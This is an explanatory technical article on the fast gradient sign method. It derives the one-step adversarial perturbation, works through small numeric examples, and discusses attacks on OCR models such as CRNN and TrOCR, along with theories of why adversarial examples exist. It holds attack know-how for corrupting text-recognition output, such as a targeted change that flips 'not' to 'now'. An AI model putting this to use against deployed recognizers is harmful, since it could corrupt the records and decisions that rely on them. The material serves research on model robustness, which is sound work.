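# The fast gradient sign method: one-step adversarial examples and their use against text recognition

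## Adversarial examples and text recognition: the background

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image to make a neural network give the wrong answer. In one step, it raises or lowers every pixel by the same small amount, choosing whichever direction increases the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to produce many such images with little computation, and it has since become a common first test of how easily a network can be made to give wrong answers.

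Text recognition, or optical character recognition (OCR), turns an image of writing into characters that a computer can store and search. Databases, search systems and automated agents use these transcripts, so a corrupted one can affect financial or legal decisions, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried FGSM on networks that pick one label from a fixed list. Some text recognizers work this way, but others produce a string of unknown length, so "error" has to be defined carefully for them.

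### Images, scores and gradients

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. Files usually store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1.

A classifier takes this list and computes one score for each possible label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. In this example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first label is right and 2.41 if the third is right.

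Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. To decide which way to adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass from the loss through the layers.

Backpropagation can compute how a model's score changes with the input pixels as well as with the weights. For example, if the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where the $x$'s are pixels and the $w$'s are weights, its rate of change is $x_1$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_1$ with respect to $x_1$. Training changes the weights while keeping the image fixed, whereas an attack changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The list of rates for the pixels is the input gradient, and computing it takes about as much computation as one training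 step on that image.

In practice, every operation between the pixels and the loss must support backpropagation. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked TrOCR, a public text recognizer, and found that neither its image preprocessor nor its inference function supported backpropagation. They therefore wrote an equivalent preprocessor and carried out the inference steps by hand.

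### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's output becomes wrong. Work on FGSM mostly measures the change with the max norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single pixel. Another measure, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points in space.

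The max norm and the ℓ2 norm can rank two changes in opposite orders. Adding 0.25 to each of 784 pixels, on the 0-to-1 scale, gives a change with a max norm of 0.25 and an ℓ2 norm of 7. Flipping one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a change with both norms equal to 1. The first change is therefore smaller by the max norm but seven times as large by ℓ2. Both norms serve as stand-ins for what a person notices, but neither measures it.

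The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Its value depends on the pixel scale, so 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. Beerens and Higham instead use ε for the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image, so their values are not directly comparable with max-norm budgets.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and sees only what the service returns, which may be a confidence score or just a label. A text-recognition service may return only the transcript.

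An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose. Beerens and Higham give a targeted example, made with the Carlini-Wagner attack (a slower, iterative method) rather than FGSM. TrOCR correctly transcribed a handwritten line as "A robot may not injure a human being". After an imperceptible change to the image, it transcribed "not" as "now".

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model often fools another, even when the models have different architectures or were trained on different portions of the data. An attacker who cannot access the target model's internals can therefore compute gradients on a substitute model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

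### The expensive method that came first

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, a year before FGSM. They looked for the image $x'$ closest to an original $x$ that the network would assign to a chosen wrong label $l$. That problem is very hard to solve directly. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out, they minimized a substitute instead:

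$$c \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x'), \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term penalizes changes to the image, and the second penalizes predictions that differ from the chosen wrong label. If $c$ is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its original label, while if $c$ is too small, the label changes but the image may be altered more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried different values of $c$, minimizing the sum for each with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that takes many steps and estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients.

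Running a separate optimization for each adversarial example is manageable for a few demonstrations, but training requires far more examples. Szegedy and colleagues had found that mixing adversarial examples into the training data could improve a network somewhat. But the weights change throughout training, and examples made against old weights may no longer fool the network, so training needs a continual supply of new ones. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so a single pass through it would require 60,000 optimizations. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this kind of training as impractical at the time because it required so much computation. FGSM reduces the work for each image to one gradient and one step.

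### Recognizing a single character

The simplest text recognizer is an ordinary image classifier that assigns a label to an image of one character. MNIST contains the digits 0 to 9 as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and EMNIST adds handwritten letters in the same format. Each label is either right or wrong, so the error rate over a test set is the natural measure of an attack.

Classifying MNIST digits is much simpler than reading a document, because someone has already found, cut out and centred each character. MNIST results are plentiful and easy to compare, but they don't cover what makes a line of text harder to recognise than a single digit.

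### Reading a word or a line

The first difficulty is that English words vary in length, while a plain classifier has a fixed number of outputs. Earlier systems either detected and classified each character separately or treated each word in a list of 90,000 as a label. Later ones take the whole word image and produce a sequence. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*, divide these systems into four stages: straightening the image, extracting visual features, sharing context between neighbouring parts of the image, and predicting the characters. Some systems skip the first or third stage. The prediction stage matters most to an attacker because it determines the form of the loss.

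**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC)** came from speech recognition and, according to the survey *Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018), entered OCR through a handwriting system by Graves and colleagues. The best-known CTC recognizer for word images is CRNN, which Shi, Bai and Yao (2015) described in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*. CRNN scales the image to a fixed height and divides its features into narrow columns from left to right. For each column it outputs a probability for every character and for one extra symbol, the blank. To get the text, the program takes the likeliest symbol in each column, merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. With dashes for blanks, "--hh-e-l-ll-oo--" becomes "hello". Without the blank between the l's it would become "helo". The training data give the word without the position of each letter,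 so the loss adds up every column sequence that collapses to the right word:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sum_{\pi:\ \mathcal{B}(\pi) = \mathbf{l}} \ \prod_{t=1}^{T} y^{t}_{\pi_t}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the collapsing rule, $\mathbf{l}$ is the true text, $T$ is the number of columns, and $y^{t}_{\pi_t}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_t$ in column $t$. Suppose there are only two columns, each with probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for the blank. The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" all collapse to "a". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, which sum to 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. In practice the sum can have far more terms. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, counts almost 10⁴⁰ alignments for 100 input steps and 50 characters. Dynamic programming makes the sum manageable by merging alignments that have reached the same point. The loss still consists of sums and products inside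 a logarithm, so backpropagation can carry its gradient back to the pixels. CTC also treats the symbols in different columns as independent given the image, so a wrong letter in one place does not affect the choice of the next.

**Attention decoders** write the text one character at a time. In RARE, the recognizer that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2016) presented in *Robust Scene Text Recognition with Automatic Rectification*, each step begins by assigning the image columns non-negative weights that sum to one. A recurrent network takes the weighted sum of the column features, called the "glimpse", together with the previous character, and produces probabilities for the next character. The process stops at a special end-of-sequence symbol. The decoder learns which letters tend to follow which, unlike CTC, according to *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition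 Models* (2020). However, mistakes can spread, because an early misreading may pull the attention to the wrong place and spoil the characters after it, according to *2D-CTC for Scene Text Recognition* (2019). The decoder receives the true previous character during training but its own last guess in use, so an attacker who reuses the training loss computes a gradient that ignores how errors spread through those guesses. Attention is also slower. Baek and colleagues measured 4.4 milliseconds per image for CRNN and 23.6 for RARE, although RARE spends some of that time straightening the image.

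**Transformer token decoders** keep the step-by-step scheme of the older attention decoders. *Orientation-Independent Chinese Text Recognition in Scene Images* (2023) describes both kinds as having an attention module and a prediction module. TrOCR is the usual example of a transformer token decoder. It resizes a line image to a fixed resolution, splits it into patches and encodes them with a transformer, a network that relates all parts of its input to one another through attention. A second transformer then generates wordpiece tokens, which are word fragments from a large vocabulary, until it produces an end token. The training loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies, so an attacker with the weights can backpropagate it to the pixels much as with a digit classifier. One wrong token can change several letters at once, though some letters may stay the same if the right and wrong tokens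 share them.

Vision-language models extend this design from a line to a whole page. Sun and colleagues trace the path from CTC recognizers through Donut and Nougat, which transcribe documents without a separate OCR stage, to GOT-OCR2.0 and DeepSeek-OCR. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page of thousands of text tokens into a few hundred visual tokens. Such models handle layout and recognition together and return formatted text. If the weights are public, a gradient attack remains possible in principle. However, a deployed service may compress the image as a JPEG, cut it into tiles and write it to a file before passing it to the model, and these steps prevent the gradient from reaching the original image.

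Most word recognition models train on computer-generated images because labelled photographs of words are expensive. The main sources are MJSynth, with 8.9 million word images, and SynthText, with 5.5 million. The real test sets are much smaller. Street View Text has 647 test images, and ICDAR2015, whose images were captured by people walking around wearing Google Glass, has 2,077. Researchers also use different versions of the test sets. Baek and colleagues warn that the choice of subset for another test set, ICDAR2013, may shift results by more than 15%, which is a good reason not to compare clean accuracies across papers. The usual source for handwriting is the IAM Handwriting Database, whose test set has 1,861 text images by 128 writers.

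### Counting the errors in a string

Some studies count a word as wrong if any character is wrong. For longer text, the usual measure is the character error rate (CER), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text.

CER can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage of wrong letters. If the image contains the word "to" and the recognizer outputs "tomato", correcting the output takes four deletions. The true text has two characters, so the CER is 4/2 = 2. An empty output has a CER of exactly 1, and only an output longer than the true text can exceed that. A mean CER over 1 is therefore a sign that the recognizer is producing text that isn't in the image. Beerens and Higham show one example, again from a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, in which TrOCR outputs "k /" over and over.

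But a low CER can hide a serious error. The robot sentence has 36 characters, counting spaces, and the attack changed one of them. The CER is only 0.03, even though the transcript means the opposite of the original. For targeted attacks, the share of images that produce exactly the chosen text is a more useful measure.

### Ink and paper

A scanned character is mostly dark strokes on a plain light background, without the many intermediate shades and texture of a photograph. In MNIST, almost every pixel is close to 0 or 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call these images "essentially binary" because each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and they use this to justify a perturbation budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. People can still read the digits easily at that budget. For their demonstration on a photograph, they used a budget equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, about 1/64 as large.

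A "small" perturbation is usually invisible on a photograph, but on a digit it may only be small enough to leave the digit legible, because a speckle of 0.25 is easy to see on blank paper, which has no texture to hide it. Two-valued pixels also limit the attacker. Clipping, which cuts pixel values back to the valid range, discards any change that would make a pixel at 0 lower or a pixel at 1 higher. If an image really is two-valued, rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 removes any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

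Photographed shop signs and street names have few of these properties. Many are blurred, curved or low-resolution, with cluttered backgrounds. For an attacker, they are more like ordinary photographs than MNIST images.

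## The theory: how the one-step perturbation is derived

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε wants the change that raises the loss the most. Finding that change exactly is infeasible for most deep networks, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which a few lines of algebra give the best change.

### The derivation

Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose right answer is $y$. Let $g$ be the input gradient, so that $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel $i$. For a small change $\eta$ to the image,

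$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The attacker controls only the sum on the right, $g \cdot \eta$, and has to make it as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below ε.

This limit applies to each pixel separately, so the problem splits into one small problem per pixel. For pixel $i$, the product $g_i\eta_i$ can't exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$. It reaches that value when $\eta_i$ is +ε for a positive $g_i$ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation and the rise in the approximate loss are therefore

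$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

The ℓ1 norm, $\lVert g \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries $g_i$. Where $g_i$ is zero, every change to the pixel does equally well. The sign function returns 0 there, so the pixel stays the same.

The formula uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. Under the max norm, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker may as well move even a pixel with a tiny gradient by the full ε. The overall scale of the gradient doesn't matter either. When a network is very sure of its answer, the gradient may be close to zero everywhere, but the attacker can still use the signs unless the computer rounds the values to exactly zero.

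With an ℓ2 budget, pixels do compete, because a large change to one uses up length that another could have had. The best step then follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists a variant called "fast gradient value", which uses the gradient's values instead of their signs. This variant changes the most influential pixels most.

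### The steps of the attack

In code, the attack is short:

1. Forward pass: run the model on $x$ to get its scores.
2. Loss: compute $J$ from the scores and the right answer $y$.
3. Backward pass: carry the gradient back to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get $g$.
4. Sign: replace each $g_i$ with +1, −1 or 0.
5. Scale: multiply by ε.
6. Add: add the result to $x$.
7. Clip: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

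$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues give a formula for the perturbation only. Wiyatno and colleagues add clipping, because the result may not be a valid image otherwise. They also warn that a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Misclassified images tend to have a high loss, so increasing the loss is sensible, but the step may not reach the boundary between two labels.

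For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong answer $t$ and goes downhill:

$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives FGSM in this form and describes it as designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted forms produce the same image, because whatever lowers the probability of one class raises that of the other. With more classes they can differ, and the choice of target affects the damage. An untargeted attack may cause only a trivial confusion, such as Wiyatno and colleagues' example of two similar breeds of sled dog. The equivalent in text would be a capital O read as a zero. An iterative relative of FGSM avoids this by targeting the label to which the model assigns the lowest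 probability.

The derivation does not require a fixed list of labels. The steps are the same when $J$ is the CTC loss, as for CRNN, or the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies, as for TrOCR. But a higher loss is a less reliable guide to the damage on a string than on a single label. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of one needed token from 0.9 to 0.0001. The summed loss rises by about 9.1, but perhaps only one token goes wrong. Halving the probabilities of ten needed tokens raises the loss by only 6.9 but might make all ten wrong, so it could easily cause a higher character error rate.

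### A four-pixel example

A logistic regression model computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into the probability of class 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. In this example, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), $b$ is 0, and the image has four pixels, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), on the 0-to-1 scale. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.6, so the probability of class 1 is about 0.65. The correct class is 1, so the loss is 0.44.

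For this model, the gradient of the loss is the weight vector multiplied by the probability minus one, or about −0.35. With ε = 0.2, the attack works out as follows:

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.35 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.53 | +0.2 | 0.5 |

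The new score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.4. The probability of class 1 falls to about 0.40, so the model now predicts the other class. The score has dropped by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 5 = 1. A drop of 0.6 would have brought it to the boundary, so any ε above 0.12 changes the prediction for this image.

The straight-line approximation gives the best direction but underestimates the rise in loss here. It predicts a rise of 0.35, but the loss rises by 0.48, to 0.91, because the logistic loss gets steeper as the score falls.

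The FGSM change has an ℓ2 length of 0.4. An ℓ2 step of the same length would lower the score slightly more, by 1.10 instead of 1, but it would move the first pixel by 0.29, which exceeds the max-norm limit.

### From four pixels to 784

Suppose a linear model gives each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit a weight of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. Each change shifts the score by at most 0.025, but the attacker can choose the directions so that the shifts add up to 784 × 0.025 = 19.6. A score of 9.8, which corresponds to a probability above 0.9999, would become −9.8. Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this to $n$ weights of average size $m$, where the score can change by $\varepsilon m n$ while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are.

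Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel is independently given an equal chance of going up or down by 0.25, most of the effects cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The attack is 28 times as strong as typical noise, though both change every pixel by the same amount. This is why a recognizer can read grainy scans well and still fail on an FGSM image that looks no worse.

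### What clipping costs on black-and-white characters

The shift of 19.6 is based on the assumption that every pixel can move both ways, which is false for a two-valued image. If the signs of the gradient are independent of the pixel values, clipping removes about half of the steps, and the shift in the 784-pixel example falls to around 9.8.

However, the signs usually are related to the pixel values. In the four-pixel model, the image (1, 0, 0, 1) has a score of 0.5, which is still correct. The attack would lower pixels 1 and 3 and raise pixels 2 and 4. With ε = 0.2, pixel 1 can fall to 0.8 and pixel 2 can rise to 0.2, but clipping leaves pixel 3 at 0 and pixel 4 at 1. The score therefore drops by 0.6 instead of 1 and ends at −0.1, which is barely wrong. With ε = 0.15, the clipped attack would fail, although the unclipped one would have succeeded.

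Only bright pixels with a positive weight and dark pixels with a negative weight can move, and both support the right answer. The blocked pixels already count against it. In a linear model, clipping therefore removes fewer steps when more pixels support the right answer, although such an image also starts with a higher score.

For a linear model, clipping after the step still gives the best attack within both the valid pixel range and the budget, because each limit restricts every pixel separately. This isn't true of the ℓ2 form, where clipping shortens the step and leaves unused length that the attacker could have used to change other pixels.

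### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

In the four-pixel example, no other change within the budget would have lowered the score further. This holds for logistic regression in general. With the classes written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the loss is

$$J = \zeta\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The function ζ, called softplus, always rises as its input rises. Making the loss as large as possible is therefore the same task as making $-y\,w \cdot \eta$ as large as possible, and that expression is linear in η, with no approximation involved. The best choice, leaving clipping aside, is $\eta = -\varepsilon y\,\text{sign}(w)$, which is the FGSM step. Substituting it gives the worst loss that any attacker with this budget can cause:

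$$J_{\text{adv}} = \zeta\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

In the example, this is ζ(1 − 0.6) = 0.91, the loss after the attack. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with $y$ multiplying the $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ term as well, which gives that term the wrong sign for the class −1.)

This loss penalizes large weights. Ordinary ℓ1 regularization (the LASSO) also penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, but it adds the penalty outside the loss, where it remains however well the model fits the data. Here the penalty is inside ζ. If $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is 8 and $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ is 1, the loss is about 0.0009, and the penalty has almost no effect. If the model fits the data poorly, the penalty remains and makes the fit worse.

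*Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (Zuo, 2018) compares FGSM training with the LASSO for one-layer models. If ε shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of training examples, the estimated weights approach the true ones at the usual statistical rate. But when the signs of the model's errors are unbalanced across the data, FGSM training adds a bias that the LASSO lacks.

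The exact solution also extends beyond the logistic loss and the max norm. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) solves the attacker's problem for linear classifiers with any decreasing convex loss. It limits the perturbation to an ellipsoid, which can allow larger changes in some directions than in others. A norm of the weights again appears inside the loss.

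Even for a linear model, FGSM is no longer exact when there are three or more classes. The loss is still convex, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box of allowed changes, where every pixel moves by the full ε. FGSM also picks a corner, but it may pick the wrong one of the $2^n$ corners for an image with $n$ pixels. Each class has its own weight vector, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually can't align with all of them.

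### Curvature in deep networks

For a smooth deep network, the straight-line approximation leaves out a second-order term:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + g \cdot \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H \eta$$

The matrix $H$ holds the rate at which each component of the gradient changes with each pixel. Under FGSM, the first-order gain grows in proportion to ε and the second-order term in proportion to ε². The first-order gain is therefore larger when ε is small enough, but the second-order term may outweigh it when ε is large.

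Two pixels are enough to show this. Suppose that the change in the loss is

$$\eta_1 + 0.2\,\eta_2 - 10\,\eta_1\eta_2$$

Both gradient components are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels. At ε = 0.01, this increases the loss by 0.011, slightly more than the 0.009 from the alternative of raising the first pixel and lowering the second. Beyond ε = 0.02, the alternative increases the loss more. At ε = 0.25, FGSM lowers the loss by 0.325, while the alternative would have raised it by 0.825. An attacker who used only FGSM might conclude that this model is robust. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one can reveal that the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign.

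Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of such units, the scores before the softmax are exactly linear within each region of input space, so they have no second-order term there. Their gradients change when the step crosses into another region, as units switch on or off. The accuracy of FGSM's linear approximation therefore depends on how much the gradient changes over a distance of ε.

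Goodfellow and colleagues tested a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on an image of a 4. They plotted the ten class scores as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence that one step works on this kind of network, though it comes from a single image and a network with ordinary training.

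Training can also curve the loss surface so that the local gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce a plot by Florian Tramèr and colleagues of such a surface for a network trained on adversarial examples. Near the original image, the gradient points towards a region of lower loss, although the loss is much higher elsewhere within the budget. Tramèr's group avoided this problem by taking a small random step first, then computing the gradient and using the rest of the budget for an FGSM step.

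### The claim that linearity is the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM as a consequence of their theory of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, and that a linear function of many inputs can change a great deal when every input changes a little. Szegedy's group had earlier suggested the opposite cause: the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks makes it possible for adversarial examples to lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

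The derivation starts from the precision of the input. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't react to changes below that level. But a linear score adds up the changes over all pixels, and with enough pixels the sum becomes large. Deep networks have the same problem because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly linear part of the curve.

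The success of FGSM was part of their evidence, since an attack derived for linear models would be unlikely to work on networks that behaved very differently. They also tried radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near a stored centre. FGSM still caused errors on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Their tests gave less support to other explanations, since neither averaging twelve networks nor using a model trained to represent the images themselves gave much protection.

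The theory also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation works if its dot product with the gradient is positive and it is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions that two models can easily share. The theory also predicts that models will agree on the wrong label, a claim discussed with the black-box tests. The explanation became popular, and in 2016 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* said that it "appears to be true".

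### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. The shift $w \cdot \eta$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score $w \cdot x$, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The perturbation's effect depends on the ratio of the two, which stays constant.

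They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, with a little added noise, and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified required ℓ2 perturbations of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible in the large images, even though they had fifty times as many dimensions.

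The same objection applies to the 784-pixel example above, because it gives the shift but not the original score. If every pixel contributed 0.05 to that score, the total would be 39.2, and a shift of 19.6 would leave the answer unchanged. The comparison with random noise still holds. The number of dimensions explains why a step in a chosen direction shifts the score so much more than a random one, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is close enough for a small step to reach.

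Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. In both classes, the left half of a 100-by-100 image is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. To fool it, an attacker has to turn a black right half grey and then lighter still, and by then a person would also say the class has changed. They admit that the problem is very artificial, but it shows that linearity in 10,000 dimensions is not sufficient by itself to produce adversarial examples.

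Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbation that fools a linear model on 3s and 7s is unlike the one that fools a deep network on photographs. The deep network's perturbation looks like meaningless fine noise. The linear model's is plainly visible, and to Tanay and Griffin it looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7, though Goodfellow and colleagues had seen nothing in it that a person would connect with the two digits. If Tanay and Griffin are right, the attack on the linear model partly draws a faint version of the other digit, which is less mysterious than a deep network failing on a photograph that looks unchanged.

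In their own explanation, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training requires the boundary to separate the classes on the sheet but hardly constrains it elsewhere. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies almost flat against the sheet, and a small step off the sheet then crosses it. In MNIST, for instance, the corner pixels are always blank. A weight on one of these pixels doesn't affect predictions on normal digits, so the training data can't correct it, but an attacker can exploit it by adding a little ink there.

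Tanay and Griffin measure a linear classifier's tilt as the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Increasing the tilt along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary more than six times closer to the class averages. They found that weak regularization produced strong tilts in support vector machines, and concluded that the worst adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting that proper regularization can avoid.

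The weak point is the step from linear models to deep ones. *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, a later account that also starts from a thin sheet of images, notes that Tanay and Griffin did the mathematics only for the linear case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a rival suggestion for how the boundary comes to lie so close to the training images: they stop influencing the boundary once the network classifies them correctly, so it may never move further away.

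### Non-robust features

If tilting is overfitting, the directions that attackers exploit should be useless for recognizing new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them are useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

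$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For a linear feature and a max-norm budget, the derivation above shows that the attacker can shift the feature's value by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$. A feature that depends on many small weights may therefore predict the label well and still become useless under attack.

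Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a new class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. They made the perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, not with FGSM. A photograph of a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images gave 63.3% of normal test photographs their true labels. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

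In a harsher version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a horse. What a person sees in the images was now consistently matched with the wrong label, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial examples come from overfitting. If the perturbations contained only one network's quirks, a second network couldn't learn from them to recognize normal photographs. The results also suggest that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar features.

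Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features are the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs". When they repeated the relabelling experiment with bugs, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. To tell bugs from other adversarial examples, they check whether a perturbation also changes the output of four other networks that differ only in their random starting weights. About 40% of the successful PGD examples hardly affected the other networks at a budget of 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of the examples built not to transfer, but for under 5% of ordinary PGD examples.

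Researchers still dispute whether non-robust features should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in any general sense. Ilyas and colleagues filtered data to keep only robust features, so ordinary training on it should give a robust network. To some extent it does, but when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network withstood PGD at 8/255 on only 2.0% of images, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the first network had gone back to using non-robust features, so the filtering had not fully removed them.

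Tilting and non-robust features can coexist. Even in Tanner and colleagues' linear model, defending some directions reduces accuracy, as one would expect of useful but fragile features, while others can be defended without losing accuracy. The balance between these two kinds of direction is unknown for text, because the relabelling experiments used photographs. Printed characters have far less texture that could contain fragile but useful patterns.

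### The method without the explanation

The derivation of FGSM holds whichever account is right, because it requires only a usable gradient and a loss that doesn't curve too much within the perturbation budget. If the boundary is tilted, the gradient points along the shortest path across it, at least in the linear case. If the network relies on fragile features, the gradient shows which pixels would disturb them.

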